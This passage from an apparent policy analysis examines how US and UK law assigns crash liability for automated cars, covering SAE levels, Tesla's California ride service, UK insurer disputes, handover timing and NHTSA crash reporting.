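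How much Tesla stood to save on injury claims is harder to judge. In the California ride service, Tesla is both the carmaker and the carrier, and a company ordinarily has to pay when a driver it employs is careless. Calling the car Level 2 therefore does little to reduce Tesla's liability there. The reduction is probably much larger for cars sold to private owners, since the careless driver is then a customer with her own insurer. In its filings, Tesla describes the driver's responsibility the same way for both.

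### Where the Level 2 question stands

Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director for consumer policy, transportation and enforcement, gave the regulator's view on a podcast on March 24, 2026: "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service." She compared Tesla's service to an Uber driver using FSD with a passenger on board, and confirmed that Tesla does not have to file the autonomous vehicle reports. She was applying the existing rules and did not decide whether they should change.

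On September 4, 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker issued a proposed decision, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which covers exemptions from carrier rules, the reinstatement of suspended permits, disclosure of where and when vehicles operate, airports, and purpose-built vehicles. It has no legal effect unless the commissioners vote for it, which they could do on October 8 at the earliest. The parties had answered detailed questions about Level 2 in January and February, but the proposal does not address them, and the only other issue it leaves in the first track of the proceeding is the carriage of unaccompanied minors. The proposal would keep the proceeding open, but any rule on consent, reports or names would have to come from a later stage. Until the CPUC acts, the existing treatment continues, which is what Lyft asked for and most of what Tesla asked for.

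### Level 3 as the hard case

A car with conditional automation passes California's test, yet it still depends on a human to respond to a transition demand.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first such system that the DMV approved for sale to private buyers in California. The 2023 permit allows it on certain freeways, in daylight, at up to 40 mph. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) operates on city streets and highways, at night and at normal speeds. It does far more of the driving than Drive Pilot but doesn't need a permit, because Tesla still requires the driver's attention, which may well be the right decision for safety.

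Conditional automation also fits badly with California's rules for ride services. The CPUC's permits are designed for companies that own and operate their fleets, so they have no specific rules for a ride-hailing driver who uses a privately owned Level 3 car. Questions in the draft order included whether such drivers should have special training and whether the CPUC should limit their hours to prevent fatigue. These questions have had little urgency because, according to the draft, Mercedes had sold only a small number of the cars in California.

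Carmakers have since made different decisions about Level 3. Stellantis presented a Level 3 system in February 2025 and had shelved it by August. It told Reuters that the technology was ready but demand was limited, and Reuters' sources also mentioned high costs and technical challenges. In January 2026 Mercedes confirmed that, after weak demand and high costs, it would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class and concentrate on a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Ford had planned to offer Level 3 in 2026, according to the CPUC's draft, but later gave 2028 as its date. General Motors also announced an "eyes-off" system for 2028. Meanwhile, in December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for use on designated roads.

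Stellantis and Mercedes cited demand and cost, and neither publicly blamed liability. That counts against the simple account that fear of lawsuits drove Level 3 off the market. A system that works only in slow freeway traffic gives its buyer little for the money, and it needs expensive sensors and backup equipment. But liability may still have contributed, because expected claims are one of the costs a maker has to recover through the price. Neither company has published how large a share of the cost this was. The switch to Level 2 in cities fits both explanations, since it gives customers a more useful feature and makes the driver again responsible for watching the road.

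### Promises to pay

Some manufacturers have offered to take on the liability that a higher rating brings. Volvo Cars made the broadest promise in October 2015, when its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, announced that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The promise did not cover the driver-assistance systems that were all Volvo sold at the time, so it cost the company nothing until it had an autonomous product to sell.

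When Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, it accepted responsibility for the car's driving while the system was on. The system's operating conditions limited that commitment to certain motorways and, at first, to speeds of up to 60 km/h. German law still requires the driver to take over without delay when the system asks her to, or when circumstances make it obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. If she ignores a request to take over and the car crashes, Mercedes can argue that she is at fault. Victims in Germany can claim from the vehicle's registered keeper and the keeper's insurer without proving fault regardless, so the commitment matters mainly when that insurer tries to recover what it paid.

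In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover accidents during automated parking, but only in China. Owners can claim for the damage from BYD instead of on their own insurance, which protects their future premiums. Parking accidents happen at low speed and usually damage property, so BYD can estimate its exposure fairly well.

Each promise is limited by the company's own description of when its system is in charge. Restricting a feature to slow traffic or parking, and selling it in small numbers, keeps the possible bill down. A company can also end its future exposure by withdrawing the feature, as Mercedes did with the new S-Class. These promises are evidence that carmakers will accept liability for a narrow, well-tested function, but much weaker evidence that one would do so for a system that drives millions of private cars on every kind of road. FSD (Supervised) comes closest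 to such a system, and Tesla told the CPUC that its driver keeps responsibility "at all times".

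## Lines drawn by whether a human must keep watch

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a vehicle is "driving itself" when no individual is controlling it and no individual needs to monitor it. The Act requires the transport secretary to list the vehicles that can safely and lawfully drive themselves in at least some circumstances. The motor insurer pays without proof of fault only if a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was to blame.

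Suppose a car steering itself along a motorway hits a man standing beside his broken-down van, and the crash also injures the woman in the driving seat. The table shows who pays. Its last column is based on what Neil Ingram, head of motor product management at the insurer Direct Line, told Insurance Times would happen if the Act did not exist.

| | Classed as driver assistance | Classed as automated under the 2018 Act | Automated, but without the Act |
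|---|---|---|---|
| The man by the van | Her insurer pays if she was careless | Her insurer pays without proof of fault | Sues the manufacturer |
| The woman in the driving seat | No claim on her compulsory cover; may sue the manufacturer | Her insurer pays | Sues the manufacturer |
| The manufacturer | Pays if somebody proves a defect | Pays if the insurer proves a defect | Pays if a victim proves a defect |

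In the first two columns the same insurer pays the man if the driver was careless. The insurer's extra cost above the line comes from crashes in which nobody was careless and from the woman's own claim. Ingram expected "one extra claimant per claim". The manufacturer's position changes less, because an insurer must prove a defect to recover its money, much as a victim would. In Britain, the increase in liability therefore falls mainly on motor insurers, and carmakers have less reason to fear the higher category than they do in the United States.

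The Act did not define "monitor". The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which reviewed the law for the government, distinguished monitoring from being receptive to a signal. In an example they borrowed from SAE, a person who notices a fire alarm or a ringing telephone has not necessarily been monitoring it. On this reading, a car can be driving itself even if it sometimes calls the human back with a transition demand, but not if it relies on her to notice a problem unprompted. A car with conditional automation can therefore qualify as driving itself. Whether a particular car does depends on how safe it is when nobody is monitoring it, and in 2020 insurers and carmakers disagreed about that.

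### What insurers offered and what they asked for

British insurers had offered to pay first. In *Driverless Cars*, their joint response to an earlier government consultation, the Association of British Insurers (ABI) and Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for motor insurers, proposed that drivers keep buying a single policy for both manual and automated driving. They opposed a separate product liability policy for automated driving, which they considered too complicated and likely to leave some victims without enough cover. In return, they asked for a new legal right for insurers to recover their costs from carmakers, software companies or others whose technology was at fault. The ABI said this right would protect owners from rising premiums.

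The Act required insurers to pay first but did not make manufacturers easier to sue. Ingram told Insurance Times that it contained "no additional rights of recovery", so an insurer would have to rely on the common law and existing product liability law, under which manufacturers have several defences. He also pointed out that a car may be several years old when it crashes and that various garages may have worked on it, which makes it hard to show whose mistake caused the accident. He still thought it right for the insurer to pay first, because a victim can then claim quickly without suing a manufacturer.

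Insurers also wanted a say in which cars qualified. While the 2018 Act was still a bill, Thatcham Research's *Insurers set out criteria for what drivers should expect from vehicles* listed ten conditions for calling a car automated:

- a name that clearly describes what the system can do
- compliance with British traffic law
- restriction to specific types of road or areas
- a clear process for handing over control
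- the ability to manage all reasonably expected situations
- adequate notice of any unexpected handover
- a safe stop if the driver does not take over
- the ability to avoid an accident in an emergency
- back-up systems
- a record of which systems were in use at the time of an accident

Nine of the ten are mainly about safety or about telling drivers the truth. The last also directly affects claims, because an insurer must know whether the car or the driver was in control to tell which rules apply. By 2019 Thatcham and the ABI had expanded the list to 12 principles, published as *Defining Safe Automated Driving*.

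### The dispute over automated lane keeping

An automated lane keeping system steers a car within one motorway lane and controls its speed without input from the driver. In June 2020 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules that many countries share, approved a regulation for such systems. It covered speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph) and gave the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a demand to take back control. If the driver did not respond, the car would stop in its lane.

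In August 2020 the British government asked whether every car approved under this regulation should count as automated under the 2018 Act. It also asked whether to allow the systems at speeds up to 70 mph, the motorway limit.

Thatcham and the ABI opposed the classification. In Thatcham Research's *Government urged to revise Automated Lane Keeping System plans to ensure road safety* (2020), they argued that the technology met only two of their 12 principles and that ministers should either call it assisted driving or wait until it improved. The count involves some judgement, since Thatcham's research director, Matthew Avery, told Insurance Times that the regulation addressed three of the 12.

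Thatcham described three situations in which it expected the system to do worse than an attentive driver:

- **Debris.** The system might not see an object on the road and would carry on at its set speed, where a driver could change lanes. Debris caused 11 serious accidents on British motorways in 2019.
- **Pedestrians.** A driver who sees somebody getting out of a broken-down car can slow down or move over early. The system could not leave its lane and, in Thatcham's view, would continue towards the person at motorway speed. Pedestrians made up 23% of those killed or seriously injured on motorways in 2019.
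- **Closed lanes.** The system might miss the red X that marks a closed lane. If it did recognise the sign, it could only stop underneath it, which would create another hazard. Cars driving in closed lanes had 70 accidents in 2019.

These accident figures come from ordinary traffic, so they show that the hazards are real but not how much more often a lane-keeping car would hit something.

Thatcham also argued that drivers would have too little time to take over. It reported that the sensors in assisted-driving systems could interpret the road up to about 120 metres ahead, which gives a driver about 4 seconds at motorway speed. Studies suggested that drivers would need more than 15 seconds to re-engage and react properly.

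The strength of this argument depends on speed. At 70 mph a car covers 120 metres in just under 4 seconds and needs about 100 metres to stop under firm braking (5 metres per second squared), which leaves almost no margin. At 37 mph it takes about 7 seconds to cover the same distance and can stop in under 30 metres, so a car that detects an obstacle can avoid it without the driver's help. A lower speed does not solve the problem of debris the sensors miss, or of a stationary car in a live lane.

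Ingram also said that without thorough testing, insurers could not price the risk accurately, and that premiums might rise if the systems turned out to be less safe than human drivers. He worried that insurers might be unable to establish who had been driving when a crash happened. He put low-speed accidents at 90% to 95% of the total, and a car that detects a crash only when its airbags deploy would miss most of them. But he said Direct Line was "fine with" strict liability for a genuinely autonomous vehicle.

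Like insurers, the British Vehicle Rental and Leasing Association had reservations about automatic listing, according to its summary of its response.

### What manufacturers asked for

Carmakers supported the automated classification. *Britain's driverless car ambitions hit speed bump with insurers* (Carey, Lienert and Bellon, 2021), a Reuters report, quoted the industry's lobby group, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), as calling the technology essential to Britain's position as a world leader in vehicle technology. Daimler, which was seeking approval for its Drive Pilot system, told Reuters that the driver could turn away from the road and surf the internet. David Williams of the insurer AXA had attended a presentation of the same system and called it "absolutely amazing, but it is driver assistance".

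Some manufacturers wanted the driver to keep part of the responsibility. The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021), the government's summary of the responses, records that manufacturers thought drivers should stay aware enough to respond to "extraordinary external conditions". Some proposed expanding the driver's "residual responsibility" to include "vigilance". The department observed that this seemed to leave the driver with a monitoring role.

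The two requests are hard to reconcile, because a car that is safe only when its driver stays vigilant fails the test for being automated. If both had succeeded, a maker could have sold a car as one that lets its driver look away, while a driver who missed a hazard would have shared the blame. The second request has a safety reason, since a driver who notices a danger should act on it. But other respondents objected that it put drivers in an impossible position and exposed them to prosecution for the technology's failures.

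### The government's answer

The department received 186 responses, 104 of them from individuals. When asked, 41% said they would be concerned if approval under the UNECE regulation automatically made a car automated, and 33% said they would not. Nine of the 12 insurance companies that responded opposed use of the system at up to 70 mph, and about half of the 12 gave detailed technical reasons, such as its inability to change lanes. Manufacturers supported higher speeds but preferred to get them by amending the regulation.

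On April 28, 2021, the UK government announced that cars with automated lane keeping could legally count as self-driving. The decision gave each side part of what it wanted. According to the Department for Transport's *Government paves the way for self-driving vehicles on UK roads* (2021), ministers kept the speed limit at 37 mph and declined to list every approved car automatically. The transport secretary would consider each model after it had passed vehicle approval, so that new evidence could count against it. This check was fairly light, since a model would be listed unless officials knew of evidence that called its safety or legality into question.

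The department gave reasons for rejecting the insurers' main point. It had concluded that the cars could and must respond to police vehicles, stop after minor collisions and recognise British road signs. It regarded stopping in lane as a last resort that would rarely be needed. It also relied on the Law Commissions' provisional view that a car can drive itself even if a human has to resume control after fair warning.

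Two details of the decision affected who would pay. The owner of a listed car would have to insure it as an automated vehicle even if she never meant to use the feature. And once a transition demand timed out, the department would no longer consider the car to be driving itself, so the driver would be responsible while it brought itself to a stop, even if she had not touched the wheel.

The new category also caused a problem in criminal law. The department found that it could not exempt a driver from the offence of stopping unjustifiably on a motorway without also exempting the car. It accepted that prosecuting a driver for a stop she could not control would seem unfair, and left the problem to the Law Commissions.

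On the day of the announcement, Thatcham and the ABI repeated that the systems "are not automated" because they rely on the driver to take back control (Automotive World, 2021). The law firm DAC Beachcroft later urged the government to define cars with the technology as incapable of automated driving under the 2018 Act (Allchorne and McCabe, 2022, *Rules on the safe use of automated vehicles*).

### Safety or money

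The insurers had both safety and financial reasons for their position, so it is hard to infer their motive from it. Motor insurers also have a financial reason to care about safety, because they pay for crashes. Williams mainly feared that drivers would trust the systems too much and have serious accidents, and Scott, the editor of Insurance Times, noted that this could increase both the number and the cost of claims. Preventing those crashes would have helped insurers and everyone else on the road.

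Some of the costs Ingram described would arise even if lane keeping were exactly as safe as a human driver. They come from the extra claimant, the difficulty of recovering money from manufacturers and the lack of data. These costs would strengthen a purely financial objection but have no bearing on a purely safety-based one. An insurer's internal pricing papers could show how much of the expected rise in claims came from these costs and how much from crashes, but no insurer published such figures during the dispute.

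Another test would be whether insurers would still have opposed the classification of the same technology if Parliament had given them the stronger recovery right they wanted. That test can't be run, but the timing of their demands offers weaker evidence. Insurers asked for a safe stop and the ability to handle all reasonably expected situations years before the UNECE regulation existed, so they did not invent these conditions to keep lane keeping off the list. But they set these conditions after the bill had already proposed to make insurers pay.

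Some people with no claims to pay also agreed with the insurers. The department found that safety and road user groups shared the insurers' doubts about the technology, and many individuals wanted the driver to stay alert at all times. Their agreement supports the safety case, whatever the insurers' reasons for making it.

Claims records could eventually show whether the insurers were right, by comparing crashes per mile in the same models with the system on and off. Insurance data is already useful in this way for driverless taxis. A 2026 Department for Transport consultation cited a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population. That result is weak evidence about lane keeping, a different technology with a human as its fallback.

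On the public record, the case against use at 70 mph was strong regardless of who would pay. The case against any automated classification at 37 mph was weaker and rested mostly on undetected objects and the danger of stopping in lane. Insurers would also have saved less by winning than the headlines suggested, because they would still have compensated most of the people injured by their customers' carelessness.

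### The guaranteed stop

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission were consulting on the same threshold while the government was making its decision. Between December 2020 and March 2021 they asked whether a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the human does not monitor it and responds only to a clear and timely transition demand. According to their analysis of *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), 50 of 84 respondents (60%) agreed, 6 disagreed and 30 gave some other answer. These counts add up to 86, so the Commissions may have counted two respondents twice.

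The main disagreement was about what the car must do if the human ignores the demand. A substantial minority wanted a car to qualify only if it could then stop safely outside live traffic. This group included AXA, Direct Line, and the law firms BLM and DAC Beachcroft, which do much of their work for insurers. AXA argued that listing Level 3 cars would reinforce misconceptions about what they could do and blur the user's responsibilities. DAC Beachcroft also doubted that anyone could regain awareness within 10 seconds unless they had already been monitoring the road to some extent.

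Besides insurers, this group included Cycling UK, Transport for London, the RAC Foundation (a motoring research charity) and the driving-system developer Mobileye. Mobileye wanted the user to engage only after the car had reached a safe state, because relying on the user any earlier risked injury. The Commissions also counted Five AI, a British developer, in this group, although elsewhere in its response Five AI seemed content with a car that stopped slowly in its lane.

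A guaranteed stop would remove the point at which responsibility returns to a human who may not be paying attention. This would make the user safer and protect her legally. The effect on an insurer's costs is less clear. Fewer cars would qualify, and those that did would probably crash less. But if the person in the driving seat claimed for her own injuries, the insurer could not argue that she had failed to respond to a transition demand.

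SMMT agreed that the user need not monitor the road while the system operates within its design limits but must remain receptive to a transition demand. It did not ask for a guaranteed stop outside live traffic, but it wanted some allowance for events the car might not notice, such as a small fire in the cabin. That issue is part of the dispute over whether users have a duty to react without a demand.

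The ABI and Thatcham separately asked for a published list of the activities that users could perform while the car drove. They added that a user who did something else might invalidate her insurance, which would move part of the cost back to her. A clear list would also improve safety, since people would know whether they could read or watch a film.

The Commissions rejected the guaranteed stop in their final report of January 2022. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so the rule would hold the car to a higher standard than a human driver. It might also delay the technology and its benefits for too long. The condition was also hard to define, because SAE's term for a safe outcome, "minimal risk condition", can mean either leaving the traffic lane or stopping within it.

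Instead, the Commissions recommended that the user become legally responsible as the driver when the transition period ended, whether or not she had taken control, and that the car be required at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The company behind the car would have to disclose how often users were likely to miss the demand to take over, and regulators could require further safeguards, such as a way to close the motorway lane immediately.

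The first safeguard gives the user a reason to respond, but it cannot help someone who is asleep or ill. When the countdown ends, she would be legally in charge of a car she is not driving, and supervising it in name only. The second safeguard is the one that protects other people in practice, and its value depends on how quickly drivers behind notice a stationary car.

### The test since 2024

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* rewrote the test. It authorises vehicles based on where and in what conditions they will travel. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass, it must be able to travel autonomously to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

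The phrase about immediate intervention helps with staff who assist a car from a remote centre, a case the 2018 wording handled badly. The Commissions were at first willing to treat a car as self-driving even if a remote assistant was watching it on a screen. Many respondents found it odd that watching from outside the car should count for less than watching from inside, and the Commissions changed their minds. Under the 2024 wording, a car can still be autonomous if a remote worker answers its requests for advice, but not if the worker watches the road ready to brake.

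The test also requires that somebody designed or adapted the vehicle intending it to travel autonomously. As in California, a maker can therefore still stay below the line by designing its car for a driver who watches the road. From January 2027, such a maker will also have to avoid words such as "self-driving" in its British marketing. A maker can no longer move a car above the line by its own declaration, because the transport secretary decides whether the car passes.

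Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps passing the test. This may be the carmaker, the software developer or a joint venture between them. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and regulators can impose financial penalties on it. The insurer still pays the victim first. *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the government is keeping the 2018 compensation model. The maker's new costs above the line therefore come mainly from regulation.

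Under the Act, the government's requirements must aim to ensure that the transition period is long enough and that the car deals safely with a user who fails to take over, but the Act does not specify where the car must stop. The ten draft safety principles that the Department for Transport published for consultation in June 2026 do not settle this either. The department left the safety of handovers to other parts of the regulatory framework. It also decided that the ability to drive without human monitoring did not need its own principle because the others imply it.

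The draft sets the standard as that of a careful and competent human driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for a machine. The department replied that a higher standard would be hard to define and could delay cars that would improve road safety. The consultation closed on September 9. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), full implementation, including authorisation, is due in the second half of 2027. The department says that no self-driving vehicles are yet operating at scale in Great Britain, so insurers have had little chance to find out how hard recovery is in practice.

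For insurers, the most important open issue is access to data. The Law Commissions recommended that companies holding data from automated cars be legally required to disclose what insurers need to decide claims, and 63 of the 80 respondents to that question had agreed. They also proposed keeping the data for 39 months, which covers the three years an injured person has to bring a claim plus three months to retrieve the records. The 2024 Act allows the government to impose such duties but does not impose them. Hogan Lovells reports that ministers have accepted the disclosure duty in principle and are still considering how to introduce it. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) noted in late July that the government had not yet responded to its wider call for evidence on the framework.

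Another disagreement is whether insurers should receive only basic status data or the fuller record of how the car behaved. Status data, such as whether the system was on and whether it had issued a transition demand, is usually enough to show that an insurer must pay the victim. To recover the money from the manufacturer, the insurer has to prove a defect, which often requires knowing what the car detected and how it responded. An insurer that receives only status data could be certain that it has to pay but have no practical way to claim the money back.

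## Lines drawn by who was in control at the moment of harm

Under a time-based test, the party driving at the relevant moment, human or machine, is responsible. Britain's 2018 Act contains such a test in the words "driving itself", and the carmakers' promises to pay for crashes also depend on one.

The car's log records who was in control, but the law still has to specify which moment counts, because control can pass to the human a second or two before impact, when she can no longer prevent the crash.

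### One crash under three rules

Suppose a car with conditional automation is driving along a motorway at 37 mph while the woman in the driving seat answers email. The law gives her 10 seconds to take over after a transition demand. A van has broken down in her lane. Eight seconds before impact, the software detects an object it cannot identify and issues a demand. She looks up with five seconds left, and with two seconds left she realises the van is not moving. One second before impact, the system switches off. The car hits the van and injures the van's driver.

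When she received control, the car was 17 metres from the van and needed about 28 metres to stop. Even if she had braked hard at once, she would have hit the van at about 24 mph.

A rule based on who was in control at impact attributes the crash to the woman. A rule that counts every crash within 30 seconds of the system being on attributes it to the machine. So does a rule that keeps the machine responsible until the transition period ends, because two of the 10 seconds were left. The 30-second window comes from a US crash-reporting order that does not assign liability, but the table applies it as a liability rule. The table also adds two variations on the crash.

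| | Control at impact | Control within the previous 30 seconds | Control until the 10-second period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 8 seconds before impact, system off for the last second | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Demand 12 seconds before impact, system off for the last second | Human | Machine | Human |
| Demand 24 seconds before impact; she takes over 4 seconds later, then looks at her phone and crashes | Human | Machine | Human |

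Asking who was in control at impact gives the same answer in all three cases, although she had the wheel for one second in two of them and for 20 seconds in the other. The maker can also influence the answer, because its software controls when the system switches off. A 30-second window removes that influence, but it counts a crash she caused by looking at her phone as the machine's fault.

The transition-period rule separates the cases better, but its result depends on the length of the period. With 15 seconds instead of 10, the machine would be responsible in the middle row. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reported that a literature review published by the British government in 2021 found no single accepted takeover time, though some of the researchers it covered considered 10 seconds adequate. In the Commissions' consultation, 28 respondents were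 worried about the length. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA suggested allowing more time after heavy rain than when the car detects a pedestrian, which would give the user the least time in the most urgent cases. The Commissions declined to set a number and left each maker to justify its own.

A user who takes the wheel early can also end up in control during a crash that is already under way. The Commissions recommended giving such users a specific defence to criminal charges where the automated system caused the problem.

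### The last seconds of real crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact" on average. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

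NHTSA gave no reason for the timing and did not accuse Tesla of switching Autopilot off to escape blame. Software that detects too late that it cannot handle the situation would produce the same pattern, and so might a driver's last-moment steering or braking. Whatever the cause, a test based only on the instant of impact would treat the human as the driver in such crashes.

Drivers can also take control without knowing it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds later. A log would correctly record that the driver was steering, but she may have thought the car was.

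NHTSA also found evidence against drivers in the same analysis. It could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for 10 seconds or more in 19 of those 59. Most of these drivers probably had time to act if they had been watching. NHTSA concluded both that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged and that Autopilot's design did too little to keep them engaged. A test based on which one party was in control at a single moment cannot account for both failures.

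### The federal reporting order

NHTSA avoids the problem of last-second handovers when it collects data. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. "Engaged" includes attempts to switch the system on, even if the car rejected them. A company that fails to report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

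The order is meant to find safety defects and does not determine who pays, but where the line for autonomy is drawn still affects what a company has to disclose.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
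| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the reporting criteria are stricter for automated driving because of its higher level of automation. This is reasonable, since no person may be watching the road. But a maker that rates a very capable system at Level 2 has to report fewer crashes. It may also not know about some crashes, because private owners have most of the cars and many models send little data back.

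NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They also had to report every automated-driving crash, however minor, and Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that the industry's paperwork has fallen from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year, partly because companies now have more practice.

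In December 2024, Carrier Management (2024) carried a Reuters report on a document from Donald Trump's transition team that recommended scrapping the order's reporting requirement as "excessive" data collection. An adviser to the transition said such recommendations came from outsiders with no role in setting policy. Tesla had the most to gain from the change, having reported more than 1,500 crashes, including 40 of the 45 fatal ones up to mid-October 2024. Two sources told Reuters that Tesla objected to the requirement because it believed NHTSA presented the data in ways that misled consumers. One said Tesla's executives had discussed with Elon Musk the need to push for the requirement's removal. Reuters could not establish whether Musk had any part in the recommendation, and neither he nor Tesla responded to its questions.

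Tesla's complaint has some merit. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said Tesla probably reports a far greater proportion of its crashes than other carmakers do, because its cars send crash data to the company in real time. He added that Tesla has more such cars on the road and that their drivers use the systems more, which may lead to more situations the cars cannot handle. NHTSA warns against using the reports to compare companies. These problems are not a reason to stop collecting them, and NHTSA said the data had influenced 10 investigations and nine recalls. Tesla later pointed to the federal reports when it argued against California's.

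The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most major carmakers except Tesla, had also called the requirement burdensome. Several commenters told NHTSA that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and made errors more likely. NHTSA agreed, noting that it often took several days to follow up on a report anyway. It extended the deadline and required fewer reports, but kept the 30-second window. In 2026, when NHTSA sought to extend the order for another three years, most of the 14 comments it received supported the extension. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential. NHTSA kept the order unchanged.

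### Duties to react without a transition demand

A user who is allowed to look away from the road might still notice a problem before the car issues a transition demand. Some rules make her responsible for responding to it, so the handover happens earlier and its timing is less certain.

SAE's text for conditional automation gives the example of a tyre blowout that makes the car handle badly. The user should feel this, turn on the hazard lights and pull onto the shoulder. Drivers using Drive Pilot in Germany must take over in "obvious circumstances" and remain "wahrnehmungsbereit", or ready to perceive. The examples suggested during the debate in Germany's upper house were important road signs and bad weather. French law requires users of such cars to be able to take over immediately to obey a traffic officer or let an emergency vehicle pass. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended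 a similar duty covering emergency vehicles and mechanical failure, but with users taking over "without undue delay" rather than immediately.

The Commissions had "grave reservations" about all of these. Even attentive drivers often fail to control a car after a blow-out, and 612 people died in such incidents in the United States in 2019. A user who is reading is unlikely to notice a road sign, or that the car has ignored it. She may not hear a siren if she is deaf or playing loud music. If she could face prosecution, she also needs to know how much delay is "undue".

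The Commissions' broader objection was that such a list may be based on what the system cannot do rather than on what a distracted person can reasonably notice. Users could then be blamed for the system's failures, though the Commissions did not accuse any manufacturer of intending this. In line with the monitoring test, they proposed that a car that cannot cope with floods or emergency vehicles must recognise them and issue a transition demand.

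SMMT, the carmakers' lobby group, agreed in principle but thought the rule needed more nuance. Its response to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission gave the example of a small fire in the cabin. The automated system might be unaffected at first and issue no demand to take over, but the user would see the smoke and smell burning. SMMT thought it reasonable to expect her to retake control, pull into the emergency lane and deal with the fire.

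The Commissions accepted that she should respond, but replied that dealing with a fire is not part of driving. That reply covers putting out the fire but not steering to the emergency lane, which is driving. If she hits another car on the way, somebody has to decide whether she was the driver. SMMT's example is also stronger than the German and French ones because she would notice the smoke even if she were absorbed in a film. A narrow duty to respond to dangers inside the car that nobody could miss would address SMMT's point without requiring her to watch the road.

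The ABI and Thatcham Research agreed with the Commissions here. They argued that a user cannot be free to do other things and also responsible for noticing emergency vehicles or light collisions. A wider duty might have given insurers an argument for paying less to a user who was hurt after failing to react, so this position does not obviously benefit them financially.

### How people assign the blame

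Where the law leaves a jury to divide fault, the outcome depends partly on how ordinary people assign blame for a shared failure. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

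Researchers at Delft University of Technology then tested whether it matters that the human could hardly have prevented the crash. They recruited 250 people with driving licences online, and each person read one of five short stories, 50 people per story. In every story, a partially automated car drives well for a long time, then suddenly requires the driver to take over. She does not, and the car crashes. She is either alert or distracted for seconds or minutes, and the distraction is either deliberate (using the entertainment system) or accidental (her mind wanders). Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer from 0 to 100.

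In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Participants rated distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points lower than alert drivers', and they linked lower awareness to less ability to take control. Yet they blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more, and whether the distraction was deliberate made no detectable difference. They did not shift any blame to the manufacturer.

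Many participants reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and failed to do so, which is a defensible view even if the promise was hard to keep. The stories were short and included no explanation of why people find supervision difficult, and most participants had rarely or never driven such a car. The experiment therefore measures first reactions, and a jury that hears weeks of expert evidence may decide differently.

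The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such a driver a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of a complex system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. When the system fails, the operator takes the legal and moral blame even though she had little control over what it did, and this protects the system and its makers. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

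Criminal cases over automated cars have also centred on the nearest human. Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, a 2023 commentary by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, describes two. The safety driver of an Uber test car in Arizona pleaded guilty to a felony after a fatal crash, and a Tesla owner in California pleaded no contest over deaths that occurred while Autopilot was on. Widen and Koopman fault the prosecutors for ignoring people's tendency to become complacent when automation works well. Still, the idea of a crumple zone does not prove that the blame is undeserved. In more than half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the driver had at least five seconds to see the hazard.

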